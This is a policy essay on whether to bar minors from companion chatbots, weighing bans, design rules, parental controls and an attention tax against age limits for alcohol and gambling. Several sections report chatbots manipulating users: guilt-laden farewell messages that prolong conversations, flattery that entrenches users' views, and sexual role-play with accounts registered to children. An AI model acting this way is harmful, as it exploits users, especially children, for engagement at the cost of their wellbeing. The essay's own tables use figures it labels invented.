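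Prohibition in the United States shows how much harm trying to change an old habit can cause. It did reduce drinking. Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel (1991) estimated that alcohol consumption first fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then recovered to 60 or 70 percent within a few years. Angela Dills and Miron (2004) estimated that Prohibition cut deaths from liver cirrhosis by 10 to 20 percent. But gangs took over much of the trade, governments lost tax revenue, and thousands of people died from drinking industrial alcohol that the government had ordered manufacturers to poison as a deterrent.

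This is strong evidence against banning a popular old product, but Scotland's minimum price for alcohol shows that some rules on old products are worth their drawbacks. This evidence is weaker against bans on new products. When the FDA acted against caffeinated alcoholic drinks in 2010, drinkers had had little time to grow attached to them, and no lasting illegal market followed.

Chatbots are somewhere in between. They are only a few years old, but around a billion people use them and many businesses rely on them. People can also run some models on their own computers, which would make a complete ban hard to enforce. It is still easy to change the default settings of popular chatbots, but it would be hard to take chatbots away from adults.

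Governments can act early without adopting permanent rules before they have evidence. A UK government review of research on social media, smartphones and AI recommends funding experiments and studies of natural experiments if ministers want causal evidence within two to three years. *BMJ Group's Adolescent social media restrictions may reduce some harms while shifting others* reports researchers' view that evaluating a wider range of effects need not delay action. A rule that starts in some regions before others, or that expires unless lawmakers renew it, would also produce evidence that a rule with a single national start date can't.

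### When strict rules for newcomers protect incumbents

Changing old habits can be disruptive enough to justify leaving an old product alone, but that disruption doesn't by itself justify a rule for a new one. That rule has to prevent enough harm to outweigh the burdens it imposes. If lawmakers forget this, they may protect a dangerous old product from a safer competitor.

A 2009 US law let cigarettes that were on sale by February 2007 stay on the market without approval, but e-cigarette companies have to convince the FDA that selling their products is appropriate for protecting public health. Most researchers think e-cigarettes are much less harmful than smoking. They may attract teenagers who would never have smoked, which is a real reason for caution, but a rule that keeps smokers on cigarettes can lead to more deaths. The Clean Air Act had a similar problem. It set stricter limits for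 new power plants than for existing ones, which gave companies a reason to keep old, dirty plants running.

Suppose an old product kills 100 of every million users a year and a new one kills 20. A safety rule would halve the new product's death rate to 10 per million but raise its price, so some users would go back to the old one. If 20 percent of a million users switched back, eight of the 800,000 people still using the new product would die each year, along with 20 of the 200,000 using the old one. That is 28 deaths instead of 20. The rule saves lives only if fewer than about 11 percent of users switch back.

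Anyone who wants stricter rules for AI because it is new should say what people would use instead. The alternative to driverless cars is mostly human drivers, who crash more. The alternative to companion chatbots might be friends, television, social media or nothing, and nobody knows the proportions. When AI doesn't replace something worse, as with fake sexual images, the objection that stricter rules protect incumbents does not apply.

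Within the AI industry, a rule that requires expensive tests for new models but exempts those already on sale would also favor companies that released early, even if their models are more dangerous. Applying the tests to old models too, after a transition period, would avoid this.

### Borrowing one tool: a tax on attention

Governments can copy part of how they treat alcohol without copying all of it. Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, propose taxing companies that earn money by holding people's attention, mainly social media platforms. It would be a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which charges a seller for harm that the seller would otherwise ignore. In their basic model, the tax per unit of attention is

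T = SMC − PMC,

where SMC is what it costs society for a platform to capture one more unit and PMC is what it costs the platform, both measured at the amount of attention that would be best for society.

Nobody knows the social cost, so they also discuss a simpler formula, which Carnovale and Ramirez proposed in 2022. The platform pays nothing for a user whose time x is below a threshold x̄, and f(x − x̄) for a user above it. Suppose the threshold is two hours a day and the tax is one cent for every minute beyond it. The platform pays nothing for someone who stays for 90 minutes and $1.20 a day for someone who stays for four hours. If it earns half a cent a minute from advertising, it loses half a cent on every minute after the second hour, so it has a reason to stop sending that person notifications.

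In this respect the tax resembles Scotland's minimum price more than an ordinary beer tax, because it targets only heavy use. It also requires no age checks. A precedent outside alcohol is the noise tax that airlines pay at several French airports, which helps fund noise reduction for people living nearby. Uganda's 2018 social media tax is a warning, since it charged users rather than companies and was meant more to silence critics than to protect anyone.

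Setting the tax would be difficult. Belgroun and colleagues list harms from poor sleep to political polarization, but much of the evidence is correlational, and the experiment in which people gave up Facebook found only a small average effect. Some of these harms also fall on users, so they aren't externalities in the strict sense. The case for taxing them depends on how freely people choose to keep scrolling. Platforms also have benefits for other people, which a true Pigouvian tax would have to subtract. If only platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union had to pay, smaller apps could be just as addictive without being taxed, and large companies might split their products to get below the limit.

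Waiting for certainty also has drawbacks. The paper cites the technology ethicist James Williams, who compared it to checking whether an approaching army has bullets in its guns. The analogy assumes that the army is hostile, which is the point in dispute. A better argument is that a low tax, which lawmakers can easily reduce, needs less proof than a ban. Consistency also requires considering other products that compete for attention, and the paper accepts this, suggesting that its scale for rating such products could extend to television and billboards.

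For chatbots, the tax would work only where companies earn more when people stay longer, as they do with advertising. Under a flat monthly fee, each extra hour of conversation adds to the company's computing costs and brings in no immediate revenue, although a lonely user who talks for hours may be less likely to cancel. Time is also a poor measure of harm for a product that some people use all day for work. A tax on companion chatbots alone would avoid much of that problem, provided that officials could define them.

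In *Social Media Bans early lessons from Australia* (2026), the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, suggests borrowing a different tool, age ratings based on risk. A platform would have to offer safer features if it wanted teenagers as customers. Unlike a single age limit for every service, this would reward a company for making its product less dangerous. It would still require some way to check ages, so it would face the same enforcement problem as Australia's rule.

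## A worked case on barring minors from companion chatbots

A rule barring under-18s from companion chatbots is a good case for the whole test. It has obvious comparators in long-standing age limits, and several legislatures have come close to adopting it.

### The law in late 2026

Most American states that regulate companion chatbots still let teenagers use them. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed 16 chatbot laws in 15 states by late August, with dozens more bills pending or dead. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts 12 states that passed companion laws in the first half of the year. Nearly all the laws make companies remind users that they are talking to a machine, and many require a reminder every three hours. At least nine states also require a plan for responding to users who talk about suicide. Colorado's law, which Murray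 covered for The Denver Post, also requires steps to prevent emotional dependence.

In October New York adopted much stricter rules, as Levy reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). From January 1, 2027, the law forbids 12 chatbot features for anyone under 18. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars outputs that suggest the chatbot is human or has feelings, flatter the user, describe sexual acts, or encourage self-harm or secrecy. A chatbot also may not use personal information that a child shared more than 12 hours earlier. Each violation can cost a company up to $25,000. Companies must leave these features out until they have checked that a user is an adult, so an adult who refuses the check can still use the restricted version.

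New York's law may come close to a ban, though the state doesn't call it one. It covers nearly any AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as Replika. The law firm DLA Piper thought a Connecticut law might in effect bar minors from all general chatbots, because engineers can't reliably stop a language model from giving every forbidden kind of answer, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a 2025 bill for a similar reason, Newsday reported. In September 2026 he signed laws that make companies assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. One of them also limits chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

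In Congress, the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from companions outright, passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April 2026. The CHATBOT Act would leave the decision to parents. Companies would have to set up family accounts, get a parent's consent before a teenager uses a chatbot, and make the most protective settings the default (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*). The Senate Commerce Committee also advanced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would limit manipulative design and ban advertising to minors, but removed the right of individuals to sue (EPIC, *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act*, 2026). The House passed its own package by 267 votes to 117, without the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026). None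 of these bills had become law when New York acted.

Other countries have taken different approaches. Italy's privacy regulator fined the maker of Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because the app had no working age checks. Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion apps to keep children away from sexual conversations. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed requiring a guardian's consent before a minor uses AI for emotional companionship. The European Parliament has called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with parental consent, in a non-binding resolution.

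Much of the pressure for these laws comes from lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that one of its chatbots had posed as a licensed mental-health professional, and eight states sued OpenAI in October. A complaint gives one side's account, which can show how a chatbot might fail a child but is little evidence of how often that happens.

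### The arguments as general rules

Gaia Bernstein, the law professor who wrote the Brookings proposal for approval and recalls, describes three layers of harm from companion chatbots. The first is missing guardrails, as when a chatbot encourages self-harm or acts out sexual scenes with a child. The second is design that keeps people talking, such as flattery. The third is that an always-available companion that never disagrees may replace the awkward encounters through which children learn to get on with others. Bernstein says most laws deal only with the first layer, while keeping minors off companions deals with all three.

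Unlike drug companies, software companies don't have to prove that a product is safe before they sell it, unless they intend it for medical use. Bernstein wants regulators to look at a product's effect on health instead of its maker's intention. Before launch, a company would have to show that its companion stays within its guardrails, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. For companions already on sale, she prefers recalls, which companies could carry out by software update. She thinks the proposed bans for minors already work as recalls, because a company can redesign its product and bring it back.

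Bernstein's argument implies a general rule that if a product harms children's health, whatever its purpose, its maker must keep it away from them until it has shown that the product is safe. Alcohol and gambling fit this rule, since minors can't legally buy alcohol or gamble. Social media doesn't, but Bernstein thinks the law is wrong there too. Video games are a harder case for her because she lists gaming among the harmful uses of screens. The rule would therefore also keep new games from children until a regulator approved them, which few lawmakers want. She could avoid this by limiting the rule to products that simulate a relationship, which most games don't do.

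The comparison with recalls fits New York's law better than the GUARD Act. A recall normally follows evidence of a defect in a particular product. New York's law lists defects, and a company that removes them can keep its teenage users. Under the GUARD Act, a company would have to turn teenagers away even if it proved its companion safe, and could readmit them only if it stopped offering a companion.

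Alex Ambrose, the policy analyst who wrote the ITIF report, thinks lawmakers are copying social media rules that don't work, such as age checks and bans. She also rejects the comparison with alcohol and cigarettes, because research clearly links those to disease and other harm and every brand contains the same dangerous chemicals. She says the evidence on chatbots is much weaker, and chatbots differ from one another. Her general rule is roughly that the law should bar children from a product only if good evidence shows that every version seriously harms them, and that otherwise their parents should decide.

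If applied evenly, this rule would let a 15-year-old into a casino with a parent's permission, because games of chance differ and most players come to little harm. Ambrose could reply that gambling takes children's money and has no educational use. Those differences are real, but relying on them means giving up the claim that a product must be uniformly harmful before the law can bar children from it.

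Her point that chatbots differ is a better argument for design rules than for leaving chatbots alone, and she supports several such rules. One would require apps with age-restricted content to check a "child flag" that a parent sets once on a device. She opposes mandatory break reminders as inconsistent, since streaming services are free to choose whether to ask if anyone is still watching. That objection is fair for a chatbot that only answers questions, but weaker for one that begs the user to stay, which no streaming service does.

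Civil-liberties groups object mainly to the age checks. In *The House Passed The KIDS Act*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, McKinney (2026) describes the House package as an attempt to control Americans' web browsing and private messaging. The general rule behind this objection is that governments shouldn't make adults identify themselves before they read or discuss lawful things. The foundation also applies this rule to social media and pornography, so its argument passes the consistency test more easily than Bernstein's or Ambrose's. Showing a driving licence in a bar is a weak counterexample, because the bartender doesn't record what the customer talks about afterwards. But the rule gives little reason to oppose a child flag, or a law that makes the safer version the default and lets adults remain anonymous.

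In *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA asked New York's governor to reject the bill as vague and said that it should protect children under 13, not 18, in line with established practice. That practice comes from a 1998 law on collecting children's data, which is a poor guide to the age at which someone can handle a chatbot that claims to love them. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies helping to draft state laws have sought wording that exempts some of their main products.

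### What teenagers use companions for

The first step is to estimate how many teenagers a ban would affect. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 72 percent had tried an AI companion and 33 percent had used one for social interaction, such as friendship, emotional support or romance. Pew asked a narrower question in a survey published in February 2026 and found that 12 percent had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. About 21 million Americans are aged 13 to 17, so these surveys imply that about 7 million have used a companion for social interaction and about 2.5 million have got emotional support or advice from a chatbot.

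Teenagers in the Common Sense survey most often gave entertainment and curiosity as their reasons for using companions. Among those who used them, 80 percent spent more time with real friends than with a chatbot. But 31 percent found talking to a companion at least as satisfying as talking to friends, and a third had taken a serious matter to a companion instead of a person. A ban would therefore remove a form of entertainment for most of these teenagers, but a minority would lose something they confide in. That minority probably includes most of the teenagers whom companions harm and most of those whom they help.

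Bernstein hopes that teenagers barred from companion chatbots would turn back to people. She points out that Americans aged 15 to 24 spent about 150 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and only 35 in 2024. But the figure was already down to about 40 minutes in 2020, before companion chatbots were popular, so they can't have caused most of the decline, and taking them away won't undo it. Bernstein also cites early research suggesting that teenagers with weak social skills are the most likely to retreat to chatbots and the least likely to seek out people. If that's right, the teenagers she worries about most would have the fewest friends to go back to.

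Many minors would use another chatbot. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI now have companion features, so a ban on specialist apps alone would be easy to get around. A ban that included general chatbots would also take away homework help. Others might look for a counselor, but Ambrose notes that about 122 million Americans live in areas short of mental-health professionals. The best source of evidence on substitutes is Character.AI, which stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. Researchers could ask its former teenage users what they did instead.

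### Trials of benefit and harm

The best trial of whether chatbots benefit their users tested one that isn't a companion. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave Therabot, a therapy chatbot that clinicians had helped build, to adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average after four weeks, much more than in a waiting-list group. The researchers watched the conversations for signs of danger. The trial shows that a carefully designed chatbot can help some adults, but not that the companions teenagers use help them. The Replika users who said the chatbot had saved them from suicide were also adults.

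The evidence that companion chatbots have faults is stronger than the evidence that they cause lasting harm. In 2025, adults working for two advocacy groups opened Character.AI accounts registered to children and counted 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation. The testers were looking for harmful interactions and decided for themselves what counted as one, so an ordinary child might encounter far fewer. But anyone can read the transcripts, and we don't need further study to know that a chatbot shouldn't role-play a sexual scene with a 13-year-old.

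Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. In about two in five farewells, the apps used tactics such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. One app told a user, "Please don't leave, I need you!" In experiments with adults, such replies produced up to 14 times as much further conversation as a plain goodbye. Participants often stayed because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves. This is good evidence that one design feature keeps people talking after they meant to leave, though it doesn't show how much harm the extra time does.

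Both sides appear to draw on the same research about flattery. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also preferred the flattering chatbot and trusted it more. Bernstein cites the harm, while Ambrose cites the preference as a reason not to ban flattery. But drinkers and gamblers also prefer products that harm them, so preference alone can't settle the matter for children.

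Bernstein also relies on research linking poor social connection with heart disease, stroke and early death. Those studies compared people with more human contact to people with less. Their findings apply to companion chatbots only if the chatbots reduce human contact, and the evidence that they do is mostly the correlation between heavy chatbot use and loneliness.

Suicide counts can't settle the question for teenagers any more than for adults. Roughly 1,400 Americans aged 13 to 17 die by suicide each year. If five million teenagers use companions and die by suicide at the ordinary rate, about 330 of these deaths would be among users even if companions had no effect. If companions raised the risk by 10 percent, there would be about 33 more deaths, and a ban that kept out a fifth of users would prevent about seven of them. Nobody could detect that reduction, because chance alone moves the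 national total by about 37 in either direction from year to year.

### Errors in age checks

Any rule for under-18s depends on telling a 17-year-old from an adult. The main methods are asking for an identity document, estimating age from a photograph, and guessing it from behavior, as ChatGPT does. Ambrose cites a figure from Yoti, a company that sells age estimation, of 99.3 percent success for 13- to 17-year-olds, but this counts any estimate under 25 as a success, not only estimates under 18.

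A simple model shows why companies use such a high cut-off. Suppose the software is right on average and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. It lets in anyone who looks older than the cut-off and asks everyone else for a document.

| Cut-off | 17-year-olds let in | 20-year-olds asked for a document | 25-year-olds asked for a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 31% | 16% | Almost none |
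| 21 | 2% | 69% | 2% |
| 25 | Almost none | 99% | 50% |

Keeping out nearly all 17-year-olds requires asking nearly all 20-year-olds for proof of age. Some adults have no suitable document, and others won't hand one over before a private conversation. Adults also have reason to worry that their documents will leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor. Users had submitted many of those images to appeal a decision about their age.

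New York's law reduces these burdens. Companies must offer at least one way to check age that doesn't need a government document or that keeps the user anonymous to them, and must delete the information immediately after the check. An adult mistaken for a minor also loses less under New York's law than under a ban, because the adult gets a restricted chatbot instead of none.

Ambrose adds that children will get around the checks. Bernstein accepts that some will, but says the goal is to make companies shut minors out by default, not to make evasion impossible. Imperfect enforcement isn't a decisive objection, since the American drinking age saves lives although many teenagers drink. Companies based abroad might ignore the rule, so Bernstein suggests making Apple and Google remove violating apps from their American stores. But app stores don't control websites, so a teenager who can't open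 one companion could still find another in a browser.

### The rule beside three older age limits

The main reason for the ban is that children can't judge the danger, so it is natural to judge the ban by the rules for other products children misjudge. The table compares it with three of those rules. Entries marked "measured" are based on collected data, and entries marked "guess" are based on argument or scattered cases.

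| | Companions, under 18 | Alcohol, under 21 | Gambling, under 18 or 21 | Social media, under 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the young | Faulty conversations (measured); number of users harmed (guess) | About eight more deaths per 100,000 people at 21 (measured) | Severe problems in 17% of Canadian teenagers who gambled online (measured, but not all attributable) | Small average effect in adults (measured); serious harm to a minority of teenagers (guess) |
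| Strength of evidence | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Mixed |
| Effect of the age limit | Unknown | 21% more days of drinking once it ends (measured) | Less teenage gambling after Finland raised its age to 18 (measured) | Share of Australian children with accounts fell from 52% to 42% (measured) |
| Benefits lost | Company, advice, practice in conversation (guess) | Pleasure (guess) | Pleasure (guess) | Contact with friends, information (guess) |
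| Countervailing risks | Worse apps (guess); stolen documents (measured at Discord, not for chatbots) | Drinking in different places (measured in one study) | Illegal websites (guess) | More use of messaging apps and games (measured) |
| Possible real differences | Answers are arguably speech; adapts to each user; companies can redesign it | The same substance in every brand | Takes money directly; regulators test machines | Carries other people's speech |

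The case for treating companion chatbots like alcohol is weaker than a list of age limits suggests. The evidence for the drinking age is much better. A company can also remove a chatbot's worst features, but a law can't make beer safe for a 12-year-old. And while a 14-year-old gains little from beer that she couldn't get from a soft drink, she might use a chatbot to practice a difficult conversation or ask a question she can't ask at home.

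Gambling is a closer match, because slot machines, like companions, vary in design. Minors can't play even the mildest slot machine, so someone who would let a 15-year-old use a companion designed to prolong conversations has to explain why the two cases differ. One difference is that companions might benefit a teenager, which hardly anyone claims for slot machines. The money spent on gambling is a weaker difference, because many companions sell subscriptions.

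Of the comparisons, social media most resembles companion chatbots in its speech, its friendships and the difficulty of checking ages, and its age limit has the weakest results. Video games, by contrast, have no legal age limit in most of the United States, although many reward players for coming back every day. A rule aimed only at long hours of use would have to cover games too.

### A ban, design rules or parental controls

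Almost every entry that matters for companions is a guess, so it helps to see which guesses change the verdict. Suppose that five million teenagers use companions, and that each year companions seriously help 1 percent of them, for instance by getting them through a crisis. A serious harm counts as much as a serious benefit. The three policies then work as follows, and all the figures are invented:

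- The ban keeps out some share of the users, who avoid the harm and lose the help. One in 10 of them moves to an unregulated app that seriously harms 5 percent of its users and helps none.
- Design rules reach 80 percent of users. They halve the harm and remove a quarter of the help, because the chatbots become less personal.
- Parental controls have the same effects as design rules on each child, but reach only 10 percent of users.

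The table shows how the net number of teenagers better off each year changes with the guesses for the share of users whom companions seriously harm and the share whom the ban keeps out.

| | Ban that keeps out 20% | Ban that keeps out 80% | Design rules | Parental controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companions harm 1% of users | −5,000 | −20,000 | 10,000 | 1,250 |
| Companions harm 4% of users | 25,000 | 100,000 | 70,000 | 8,750 |

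If companions harm few users, the ban does more harm than good, and better enforcement increases the net harm. If they harm many, a well-enforced ban is the best of the policies, while a badly enforced one does some good but much less than design rules. At 80 percent enforcement, the ban does better than design rules when companions seriously harm more than 2.5 percent of users, but at 20 percent enforcement it never does. In the early Australian results, the share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, which is closer to the 20 percent case.

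The result also depends on how well design rules work. If the rules removed only a tenth of the harm instead of half, they would benefit 6,000 teenagers when companions harm 4 percent of users, fewer than even the badly enforced ban would. Supporters of a ban have reason to expect such a small effect, because a company can pass a test on sexual content and still build a product whose whole appeal is that it feels like a friend. Bernstein's third layer of harm comes from the friendship itself, so someone who thinks that layer is the most serious should trust design rules less.

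The estimate for parental controls is generous if the controls are optional. In 2024 the head of Snap told the US Senate that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and about 200,000 parents used its supervision tools. The CHATBOT Act would reach many more families by requiring a parent's consent. Controls also depend on parents having time to use them and acting in the child's interests. Teenagers who confide in a chatbot because they are afraid of their parents would lose the most from them.

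The calculation leaves out adults. Under the GUARD Act, every adult who uses a chatbot would have to prove their age, a burden that grows with the number of adult users, while the benefit depends on the number of teenagers. Design rules that apply to everyone would need no age check but would remove features that many adults want. New York's compromise, which lets adults choose between the age check and the restricted version, burdens them less than the GUARD Act would.

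The evidence is good for design rules that ban sexual scenes with children, encouragement of self-harm, and pleas not to leave, but much thinner for two other parts of New York's law. One bars unprompted questions about a child's emotions. If a girl writes that she has failed an exam and her parents will be furious, a chatbot that asks whether she feels safe at home might break the law. The other is the 12-hour limit on using personal information, which has no exception for safety. Read literally, it requires a chatbot told about suicidal thoughts on Monday morning to ignore them on Tuesday. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by Levy, doubts that the law makes clear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

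A design rule must also pass the consistency test. If emotional appeals that bring children back are wrong for chatbots, they are also wrong for other apps. Duolingo, a language-learning app that many children use, is known for sending sad messages from its cartoon owl to people who skip a lesson. Lawmakers could reply that a child knows the owl is a cartoon, whereas a companion talks like a person and remembers secrets. That explains a stricter rule for companions, but it doesn't explain having no rule for other apps that use guilt to bring children back.

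Companion chatbots for minors face lighter rules than alcohol or gambling and, in some states, stricter ones than video games. Much of the gap with alcohol exists because alcohol's harms are better documented, it has no benefits for children, and no version of it is safe for them. These differences explain less of the gap with slot machines, so there is a fair case for tightening the rules on companions that use similar methods to hold a user's attention. Targeted design rules do this with fewer downsides than a ban, and in the invented figures they do some good whether companions harm many teenagers or few. Someone who wants a full ban also has to defend the claims that companions seriously harm a larger share of their users than they help and that the ban would keep most teenagers out.

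New York could help test the first claim. Its law takes effect on January 1 and many other states have milder rules, so researchers can compare its teenagers with those elsewhere before and after that date. They can also look for a jump in distress or loneliness when New Yorkers turn 18 and can unlock the full version, using the method Carpenter and Dobkin applied to alcohol at 21. To learn how well a ban keeps teenagers out, researchers would need to study a place that adopts one.
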